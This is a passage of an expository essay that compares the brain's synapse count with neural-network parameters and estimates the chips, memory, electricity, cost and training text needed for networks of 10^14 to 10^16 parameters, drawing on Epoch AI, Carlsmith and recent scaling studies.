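Based on the measured total, the language areas have 17 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters. The hearing areas have thousands of times as many synapses as Whisper has parameters, although Whisper transcribes speech nearly as well as people do. A parameter may be worth more than a synapse in such tasks, but the brain areas also do much more than these tasks require. Hearing includes locating sounds and recognising voices, and vision includes following a moving, three-dimensional scene and guiding the hands. Language is also hard to compare, because a person talking about a subject draws on knowledge stored outside the language areas.

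A network that only handles text could presumably do without much of what the brain uses for the senses and movement, but the target would fall only modestly. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but in the comparison it has only 500 billion to 1 trillion synapses, at most 1% of the low estimate for the whole brain. Even if half of the cortex served only the senses and movement, leaving it out would reduce the target by no more than a factor of two.

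For the whole brain, the comparison gives the equivalent of 10 to 30 trillion parameters. Much of the difference from 10^14 comes from assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron, so the lower estimate isn't independent evidence that a synapse is worth less than a parameter.

### Operations per second

Another question is how much arithmetic a computer would need to match the brain, regardless of its number of parameters. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

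The mechanistic method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's low-level workings in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks. If 10^14 synapses each pass on one signal a second, the model would need 10^14 FLOP per second at one FLOP per signal, or 10^16 at a hundred. Carlsmith's full range is wide, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, because little is known about how much detail is required.

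The functional method takes the computing power needed to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, chosen because computers can already approximate it, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith put little weight on the results, but thought they were weak evidence that the mechanistic range was not far too low.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith and several experts considered it very likely that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP needed to match it. If so, matching it would take at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

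The communication method uses how much information the brain's parts can exchange as evidence of how much the brain can compute. Carlsmith saw several problems with it.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain on its tasks. This estimate covers running a suitable program, but not how to train one.

A rate of computation can't be turned into a number of parameters without knowing how often the network uses each one. A use takes about 2 FLOP, so a dense network that performs F FLOP per second and uses every parameter r times a second has

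N = F / 2r

parameters. At 10^15 FLOP per second and ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, N is 5 × 10^13. At one token a second it would be 5 × 10^14. Carlsmith's mechanistic range, at ten tokens a second, stretches from 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15.

Even this conversion fails for networks that leave most of their parameters idle. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token, so 10^15 FLOP per second would run it at nearly 5,000 tokens a second. The Persia recommender stored 100 trillion parameters and did almost no arithmetic with them. Most synapses are also inactive at any given moment. Carlsmith's estimates are therefore a better guide to how many active parameters would match a brain, while the synapse count is closer to a total parameter count.

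The central estimates put the brain somewhere between 10^13 and 10^15 parameters, excluding the one based on the seven-layer imitation, which Spieler and colleagues replaced with a model about a thousandth of its size. One parameter per synapse falls near the middle of this range and is a reasonable convention, but a network of 10^14 parameters could be anywhere from a tenth of the brain's size to ten times its size.

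### What performance shows about size

If a network can do a task, it has enough parameters for that task. Chinchilla has about one parameter for every 1,400 synapses in a brain, yet it scored nearly twice as high on the MMLU exam questions as paid online workers, who had averaged 34.5%. The networks of 2026 beat most people on much harder tests of mathematics, programming and science. Mythos 5 would be brain-sized only if it had 12 times as many parameters as the industry estimate.

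So there is no general threshold at 10^14 parameters below which a network can't do difficult intellectual work. But these results don't establish how many parameters a synapse is worth, because an exam taken after training can't show whether the brain needs its extra synapses to learn from less experience. A fair comparison would require giving a person and a network the same experience, and nobody can do that.

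The same networks still do poorly at some things most people find easy, such as handling unfamiliar objects in a cluttered kitchen or learning a new job over several weeks. There are simpler possible explanations than a shortage of parameters. Text contains little of what people learn by touching things. Developers also usually stop adjusting a network's parameters before they release it, so it can't store new skills in them afterwards. A network of 10^15 parameters trained and released the same way would have both problems.

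Better evidence for a threshold would be an ability that appeared only in networks above a certain size, when smaller networks given the same kind of training all lacked it. The scaling laws show no jump, but they were measured on much smaller networks, and a smoothly falling loss can hide a sudden improvement on a particular task. Some abilities may therefore have a threshold that nobody has reached, but there is little reason to expect it at the number of synapses in a human brain. That number evolved under limits such as the energy a brain consumes and the size of a head at birth, and neither applies to an artificial network.

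## The chips, memory, power and money required

The supply of chips, electricity and money limits the size of an artificial network. A developer needs enough memory to hold the network and enough computing power to train it. Under the Chinchilla law, the computing power needed grows much faster than the memory as the network gets larger.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A network that only answers questions can store each parameter in two bytes or fewer. Training needs more memory. The standard method, mixed-precision training, does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but adjusts the parameters in 32-bit ones. With Adam, a common optimiser, it takes 16 bytes per parameter, according to *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019). The parameter takes two bytes, and its gradient, which shows how the loss changes with that parameter, takes another two. The optimiser, which turns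 gradients into adjustments, uses the other twelve. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradients and another of their squares, at four bytes each. It also needs a four-byte copy of the parameter, because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the three test networks would take up 1.6, 16 and 160 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Fan, Narayanan and colleagues used Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with about 298 gigabytes of fast memory, in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026). The test networks would fill the memory of about 5,400, 54,000 and 540,000 of these chips.

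Training also requires memory for activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 60 gigabytes for the activations of 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens each, on top of 24 gigabytes for everything else. Engineers can cut the 60 gigabytes to about 8 by keeping only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the computation.

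The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each chip a complete copy of the network and different text to work on. This fails once a copy no longer fits on one chip. A method called ZeRO divides the stored values among the chips in three stages, first the optimiser's values, then also the gradients, and finally the weights. For a network of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, the memory needed per GPU falls from 120 gigabytes to 31, then 17, then under 2. The first two stages add no traffic between chips. The third adds 50%, because each chip has to fetch every layer's weights shortly before using them.

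If the weights arrive late, the chip sits idle, and if they arrive early, they take up memory. Fan and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, schedule a separate fetch of weights for each matrix multiplication instead of one for a whole layer. On 256 to 1,024 chips, their method was 5 to 55% faster than an existing Nvidia program that also splits the network across chips.

A larger network does not in itself make the fetching harder to hide. Suppose W weights take up one byte each, the connection carries B bytes a second and the chip performs F operations a second. Fetching the weights takes W/B seconds. Using them on s tokens takes 2sW/F seconds. W cancels, so the chip stays busy as long as

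s > F / 2B

At the speeds Nvidia reports, that means roughly 600 tokens within a group of 72 closely connected chips and 5,300 between groups. In Nvidia's largest run, each expert received about 10,000 tokens. Very sparse networks have more trouble, because each expert receives only a small share of the text.

### Keeping the network in ordinary memory

The chips that do the arithmetic don't have to hold the whole network. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept all the weights, gradients and optimiser values in a server's ordinary memory and sent the weights to a single GPU one layer at a time. While the GPU works on one layer, the next one arrives. The layers are sent again for the backward pass, and the gradients return to the server's memory. The server's processor then adjusts the weights, which takes little arithmetic but requires reading and writing every stored value. Copying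 values between memory and GPU took up most of the time for M6-10T, but MegaTrain does much of this copying while the GPU is computing.

With 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, one H200 GPU could train networks of up to 120 billion parameters. The figure is this high because Yuan and colleagues count only 12 bytes per parameter, leaving out the 32-bit copy of the weight. They price ordinary server memory at $5 to $12 per gigabyte, so 1.6 petabytes would cost $8 to $19 million, and 160 petabytes would cost less than $2 billion.

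But one GPU is still far too slow for the arithmetic. MegaTrain sustained just over 250 trillion operations a second with a network of 32 billion parameters. At that speed, one GPU would need about 150 million years to perform the 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP that the Chinchilla law gives for a dense network of 10^14 parameters. Yuan and colleagues designed MegaTrain mainly for adapting networks that others have already pretrained.

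### How long the arithmetic takes

Fan and colleagues' largest run used 12,288 GB300 chips to train a mixture-of-experts network with 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active. Each chip averaged 1,060 teraFLOP (1.06 × 10^15 operations) a second. The chips have 3.7 petabytes of memory in total, enough for about 230 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each if activations took no space. But at that speed, they would need 2,900 years to train a dense network of 100 trillion parameters on the compute-optimal amount of text.

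A cluster of 550,000 such chips, slightly more than are needed to store the largest test network, would perform 5.8 × 10^20 operations a second. The cluster would train the sparse network of 250 trillion parameters, which requires 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP by the informal estimate, in about 7 years. The smallest dense test network would take 65 years. The sparse column in the table uses the same recipe as the informal estimate, with one parameter in 32 active.

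| Total parameters | Memory for training | GB300 chips needed to hold it | Time on 550,000 chips: dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Sparse, 350 tokens per active parameter | Dense, one pass over 10^12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1.6 petabytes | 5,400 | 65 years | 1.1 years | 12 days |
| 10^15 | 16 petabytes | 54,000 | 6,500 years | 110 years | 4 months |
| 10^16 | 160 petabytes | 540,000 | 650,000 years | 11,000 years | 3.3 years |

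In a one-year, compute-optimal training run on GB300 chips, memory stops being the main limit at about 15 billion parameters. Storage requires 16N/M chips, where M is the memory of one chip in bytes. The arithmetic requires 120N²/(FT) chips, where T is the length of the run in seconds. At 10^14 parameters, the arithmetic requires nearly 7,000 times as many chips as storage does.

Memory becomes the limit if a very large network can learn from very little text. The 5,400 chips that could hold a dense network of 10^14 parameters would make one pass over Branwen's 100 million words in about four hours if they kept up Nvidia's speed.

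The times in the table are probably too short. In Nvidia's run, each chip processed its own passage of 8,192 tokens at every step, for a total of 101 million tokens. With 550,000 chips, a step would cover 4.5 billion. Beyond a certain point, adding text to a step does little to speed up learning. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI, assumes steps of 60 million tokens. To keep steps near that size, engineers would have to divide the work on each passage among many chips, which would then spend more time exchanging results. When Nvidia doubled the number of chips from 6,144 without enlarging the step, each chip ran 8% slower. According to the Longterm Wiki, another Epoch AI paper finds that on current hardware, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic in runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

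Nobody would start a 65-year run in any case, because a developer could finish sooner by waiting for better chips. The computing performance that a dollar buys rises 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a developer facing a 7-year run could wait 2.6 years, spend the same money on chips with 2.8 times the total speed and finish two years sooner. By the same reasoning, no run longer than about two and a half years makes sense. Better algorithms shorten that limit further, and in its 2024 study Epoch AI considered runs of more than a year unlikely.

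### Cerebras's human-scale network

Cerebras made a network of this size sound much more practical in 2021. It allowed 20 bytes of storage per parameter, close to the ZeRO figure, and its machines stream the weights to the wafer much as MegaTrain streams them to a GPU. VentureBeat (2021) reported that up to 192 machines could work together on one network. James (2021), a Cerebras co-founder, warned that learning to use networks of this size would take a lot of trial and error.

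Whether a cluster of 1,000 machines could train a dense network of 10^14 parameters in one year depends mostly on the amount of text. With 300 billion tokens, the number used to train GPT-3, each machine would have to sustain 5.7 × 10^15 operations a second, about as much as five GB300 chips. With the 2,000 trillion tokens that would be optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, each machine would have to be nearly 7,000 times faster. A one-year run is therefore conceivable only with about one token for every 333 parameters.

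Cerebras also offered "selectable sparsity", which lets users choose what share of the weights to set to zero. The chip skips the arithmetic for those weights. If nine tenths of them are zero, each machine needs only about 6 × 10^14 operations a second for the GPT-3-sized text, but the network then has 10^13 working weights, a tenth of the number of synapses in a brain. In a mixture-of-experts network, by contrast, an expert that isn't used for one token is still trained on others.

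### The largest data centres

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, as the largest known AI data centre. Its computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts, and its capacity equals that of 1.475 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s in 72 days, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. At the same rate per H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 would perform 5.9 × 10^20 operations a second, about as many as the 550,000 GB300 chips in the table. The times in the table are therefore roughly what the largest known data centre could achieve if it did nothing else.

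Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, is second in power at 1,037 megawatts. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks total 15.7 gigawatts. These figures are estimates from satellite images and permits, and about four in five power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The most powerful site under construction is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts planned for 2028. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

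Training the sparse network of 250 trillion parameters in one year would take about seven data centres the size of Colossus 2. Their computing hardware would draw 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads typically multiply that by 1.3. The total would therefore be more than 11 gigawatts, about New York City's peak demand. The dense network of 100 trillion parameters would need 65 such data centres and about 105 gigawatts, more than a fifth of average US electricity output in 2023.

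Developers have so far used only a small part of this capacity on any single network. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 could repeat it in ten days. One reason for the small share is that developers also need chips for experiments and for running finished networks. Epoch AI estimates that these two uses and training each account for about a third of AI's power demand. Another reason may be disappointment with scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was not rated markedly better than smaller networks, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier network. Some people in the industry blame weaker algorithms at xAI, so this may show little about the effect of size itself.

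### Epoch AI's limits to 2030

In its August 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is enough for the sparse network of 250 trillion parameters, but only a sixth of what the smallest dense test network needs. Epoch AI also estimated how large a run each possible limit would allow on its own.

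| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Text and other data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

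Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 required 27 megawatts of power capacity for the chips and their supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to use a quarter of the energy per operation, 8-bit numbers to halve it again, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. Money was a smaller obstacle to supplying that power, since new power plants would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips. Connecting the plants is slow, though, because a transmission line typically takes about ten years to complete.

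The limit in the last row of the table matters most for networks beyond 10^14 parameters, because buying more chips doesn't remove it. When several chips share a multiplication, they must exchange results before starting the next one. Epoch AI puts the minimum time for each multiplication and exchange at 13.7 microseconds. A transformer layer has four multiplications in a row, and each training step passes through the layer twice, so each layer adds about 110 microseconds to a step. The study rounds this up to 120 and assumes 20 tokens per parameter and a number of layers that grows with the cube root of the parameter count. Under these assumptions, the largest network that developers could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters.

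On these assumptions, the minimum training time grows as N^(4/3), from about three weeks for 10^14 parameters to 14 months for 10^15 and 26 years for 10^16. With a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which is more realistic for chips spread over many servers, these times become about ten weeks, four years and 87 years. Larger steps or fewer layers would shorten all these times, but nobody knows how much engineers could change either at this scale.

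Distance between sites is less of a problem. Epoch AI calculated that data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre could exchange corrections 240 million times in 300 days, while the smallest dense test network would need only 33 million steps. Each exchange would involve so much data that a single 2024 switch would take about 31 seconds to carry it, but the connections Epoch AI projects for 2030 would take only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

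Since 2024, construction has gone at least as fast as the study assumed. Two sites already exceed a gigawatt, the bottom of the study's range for 2030. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

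Newer forecasts put the power needed in 2030 at about the same or higher. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training run that year to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection that the leading cluster in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

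The growth of individual training runs is less certain. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but even fourfold annual growth from the largest run of August 2024 would have reached about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2026. That is slightly more than Grok 4 used, though larger undisclosed runs may exist. Epoch AI also estimates that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from training for longer, so growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening.

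The study also assumed that the leading American company might hold a third of the country's AI power capacity and devote up to 80% of it to one training run. That now looks generous, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used for research and running its products. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still forecasts continued growth until 2030, but lists investors losing confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

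### What each network would cost

Patel's 2023 estimate of $300 million to train a compute-optimal network of 1 trillion parameters implies 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Three years of improvement at 49% a year raise that to 1.3 × 10^18. A second method gives a similar answer. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes about half of training costs to GPUs, so $60,000 is a reasonable total for one chip with its share of other equipment and energy. If the chip ran for four years at the speed Meta achieved, two years of the same annual improvement in performance per dollar would bring the result to 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The table uses the lower number, and the higher one would make training about 30% cheaper.

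| Total parameters | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Sparse, 350 tokens per active parameter | Dense, one pass over 10^12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $900 billion | $16 billion | $450 million |
| 10^15 | $90 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $4.5 billion |
| 10^16 | $9,000 trillion | $160 trillion | $45 billion |

These prices assume late-2026 chips at Nvidia's or Meta's efficiency and one successful run, and they exclude the cost of text, staff and experiments. They also spread the cost of the hardware over its working life. A developer who bought all the chips for a one-year run would have to pay several times as much at the start, then find other work for them. The last column is the least reliable, because storing a very large network during a short run would require many more chips than the computation alone.

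The sparse network of 250 trillion parameters would cost about $100 billion. The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The price of the frontier* (Poleg), which uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 49% improvement in chips, this accounts for the fivefold growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from higher spending.

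Companies already spend sums of roughly this size on AI as a whole. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had capital spending of $413 billion in 2025, projected to reach $600 to $700 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). A sparse network of 10^14 parameters would cost about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in five months at that rate, and a dense one would cost more than the four larger companies together were expected to invest in 2026. At 10^15 parameters, a dense network trained on the compute-optimal amount of text would cost one and a half times what all the world's workers earn in a year, which Epoch AI puts at about $60 trillion.

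## Whether there is enough text to train on

Under the Chinchilla law, a dense network of 10^14 parameters needs 2,000 trillion tokens. A developer with enough money can buy more chips, but the web contains a limited amount of text. Whether there is enough to train such a network depends on how much good text people have written and how many times a network can train on the same text before it stops improving.

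### How much text the web holds

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how much text is on the web for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). Nobody has a list of all web pages, so they estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages, which was also their median estimate (95% interval 100 to 1,200 billion). An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the archive behind most of GPT-3's training text, has about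 130 trillion.

One estimate of the amount of text on the whole web is based on the number of people writing on it. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, judging by statistics from large platforms. Scaling this by the number of users in each earlier year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens (1,900 to 5,200 trillion). This total includes social media posts and other text that search engines can't reach.

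Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judge the quality of text by how well a network performs after training on a given amount of it. From two studies of filtering, they judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without significantly harming performance. That is 50 to 200 trillion tokens for the indexed web. They then multiplied the result to allow for several passes over the same text. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Because this includes repeated passes, the amount of different good text is probably nearer 100 trillion.

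Counting only high-quality text gives a much lower number, about 10 trillion tokens on the public internet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI gave the same figure in 2022 but raised it fivefold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than books and scientific papers. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used filtered collection keeps 2.4% of its raw web text. At that rate the indexed web would yield 12 trillion tokens, though some of what the filter removes is duplicates.

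### The forecast and the networks of 2026

In 2022 Epoch AI expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. The revised forecast has a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Villalobos and colleagues started from training sets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and combined two projections. One assumed that training sets would keep growing 2.4 times a year, and the other assumed that they would grow with the expected increase in compute, at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who trained small networks on unusually large amounts of text would run out sooner, in 2027 if they used five times the Chinchilla ratio and in 2025 if they used 100 times.

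Developers who publish figures still train on much less text than the full stock. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. *Kimi K2* reports 15.5 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, but its tokens are longer than usual, so the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens for other networks.

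If training sets had grown 2.4 times a year, they would have reached nearly 60 trillion tokens by 2026. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024 and DeepSeek used 33 trillion two years later, which implies growth of only about 1.5 times a year. Starting from 33 trillion, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028 at the faster rate and in late 2031 at the slower one. Both dates are within Epoch AI's range, although the leading American developers may already use more text than is publicly known.

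Sparse networks are part of the reason for the slower growth. V4-Pro has only 49 billion active parameters, according to DeepSeek. It therefore trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, 34 times the Chinchilla ratio, while using about a ninth of the effective stock.

### How far the text falls short

The table shows the text each test network needs, divided by the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. The ranges in brackets use Epoch AI's interval for the stock, 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The sparse networks use one parameter in 32 on each token.

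| Total parameters | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Multiple of the stock | Sparse, 350 tokens per active parameter | Multiple of the stock | Sparse, 20 tokens per active parameter | Multiple of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2,000 trillion | 7 (2 to 20) | 1,100 trillion | 4 (1.1 to 11) | 63 trillion | 0.2 (0.06 to 0.6) |
| 10^15 | 20,000 trillion | 67 (20 to 200) | 11,000 trillion | 36 (11 to 110) | 630 trillion | 2 (0.6 to 6) |
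| 10^16 | 200,000 trillion | 670 (200 to 2,000) | 110,000 trillion | 360 (110 to 1,100) | 6,300 trillion | 21 (6 to 63) |

A developer could already find enough text to train a sparse brain-sized network at 20 tokens per active parameter, though a smaller network would probably do as well for the same money. If Gwern Branwen is right that a very large network can learn from little text, there is ample text at every size. In all other cases, the developer needs to get more out of the existing text or find more elsewhere.

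### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what a repeated token is worth. They replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, D', the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

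U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant, estimated from the experiments at about 15. When R is small, D' nearly equals the total number of tokens the network reads. Four passes are equivalent to 3.7 times U tokens of fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to only 10.5 times U, and D' never exceeds 16 times U, however many more passes the developer adds.

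In their largest comparison, the loss of an 8.7-billion-parameter network trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens was only 0.5% higher than that of a network trained on one pass over 178 billion different tokens. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter network did almost as well with two passes over 200 billion tokens as with one pass over 400 billion.

By this formula, 100 trillion good tokens, read about 18 times, could train a network as well as 1,100 trillion different tokens, which is enough for the sparse 10^14-parameter network in the middle of the table. But the result depends heavily on R*. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to 500 training runs and got an R* of 4.4 for dense networks. With that value, the 100 trillion tokens are equivalent to at most 540 trillion, too few for the 10^14-parameter network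 however many times it reads them. R* rose to 6.9 with a training method that keeps half the weights at zero and keeps changing which half, a different kind of sparsity from that of a mixture-of-experts network.

The formula also leaves out the harm that too many passes over the same text can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that this harm grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per unique token. The paper added a penalty for this to the Chinchilla formula and tested the revised formula on 500 million tokens. At equal compute, a network with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7 (lower is better). A network with 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, as the ordinary Chinchilla formula would recommend, reached 20.4. Weight decay at ten times the usual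 strength cut the penalty by about 70%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by finding how much fresh text would have given each network the same loss. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D/N is the total number of tokens read per parameter. That is five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 11 at 350. The order of reading matters too, since going over one portion of the text repeatedly before moving to the next did much more harm than spreading the repeats out.

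It is still unclear how large a network a fixed amount of text can support. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters, and any further compute makes the network worse. At the same ratio, the largest useful network for 100 trillion good tokens would have about 30 trillion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues, with the same 500 million tokens, still benefited from using 2.2 billion parameters, which would scale to 440 trillion parameters for 100 trillion tokens. A brain-sized network falls between these two extrapolations. The two teams used different web texts and training recipes.

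A network this large would probably use a mixture-of-experts design, which tolerates repeated text less well than a dense one. Jha and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were unique. Repetition began to harm small dense networks at about eight passes over the text, and mixture-of-experts networks with the same number of active parameters at four. By 32 passes the mixture-of-experts networks were much worse than the dense ones. The harm depended on total parameters, so experts that are idle on most tokens still add to it. Strong dropout kept the mixture-of-experts networks ahead of dense ones even beyond 64 passes, but no method made repeated text as good as fresh text.

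A developer can also repeat only the scarce part of a mixture. Jha and colleagues found that repeating scientific papers did less harm when the papers were mixed with web text that the network read only once, but mixing did not reduce the harm from repeating computer code. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), based on more than 2,000 training runs, also reports that plentiful general text helps prevent overfitting on a scarce source.

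### Rewriting web pages

A language model can turn one page into many by rewriting it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote each page as an encyclopaedia article, which reduced the average length from 1,243 tokens to 708. If 100 trillion good tokens shrank in the same proportion, a developer would need to add about 33 new versions of every page to reach 2,000 trillion.

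A rewriting model with 3 billion parameters would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to read the pages and write the new versions. That is roughly ten times the compute used for Kimi K2's pretraining, but only 1/40,000 of what the dense 10^14-parameter network needs. A larger rewriting model seems to offer little benefit. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports only marginal gains from increasing the rewriter from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds that 1 billion is enough for most instructions.

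In the 2026 study, adding rewritten text raised scores by similar amounts in networks of four sizes, from 4.7 to 5.2 points. Chance differences between runs were under half a point. Every share of synthetic text from 10 to 90% helped, and 60 to 80% worked best. Rewriting pages as structured teaching material worked better than plain paraphrasing. Some original web text was still needed for common sense and variety of language.

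*BeyondWeb* found that a 3-billion-parameter network trained on its rewritten text beat 8-billion-parameter networks trained on other collections of synthetic text. The researchers also run a commercial-scale system for preparing training text, so they have an interest in the result.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that training on rewritten text scored 4.1 percentage points higher than repeating the original text. However, rewriting took 5.0 times as much compute as repetition for a network of 400 million parameters and 2.6 times as much for one of 1.1 billion. Most of the extra compute went into training, and a smaller part into preparing the text.

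None of this shows that the 33rd version of a page would still be useful. Rewriting a page adds no facts unless the rewrite is unfaithful, and then the additions may be false. A faithful rewrite can help a network recognise the same fact in different words, but that benefit must shrink as the versions accumulate.

### Pictures, video and speech

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Together with the text, this would be nearly enough to train the dense 10^14-parameter network. But the conversion is little more than a guess. One study found that a picture carries at least as much information as about three tokens, whereas the software that prepares pictures for a network often turns each one into hundreds. The team chose a middle value of 30 tokens per picture and used the same value for each second of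 video. Choosing either extreme would change the totals about tenfold.

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 100 trillion tokens for all video may also be three times too low, even on their own assumptions. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube a year, which at 30 tokens a second comes to 300 trillion tokens in ten years. But if most of what a language model can learn from a video is in the speech, 30 tokens a second is far too high. People speak at most four or five tokens a second, so ten years of YouTube could contain no more than about 50 trillion tokens of speech, even if someone talked throughout every video.

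Raw counts of data can also overstate how much is useful for training. The camera sensors made in 2020 could together record 2 × 10^17 seconds of video in a year, a thousand times the amount of video on the web, but nearly all of it would show empty rooms and passing traffic. Astronomy and genetics produce even more data, most of it repetitive or noisy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph and that developers would need new techniques for models to learn much from video.

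### Private messages, hired writers and working agents

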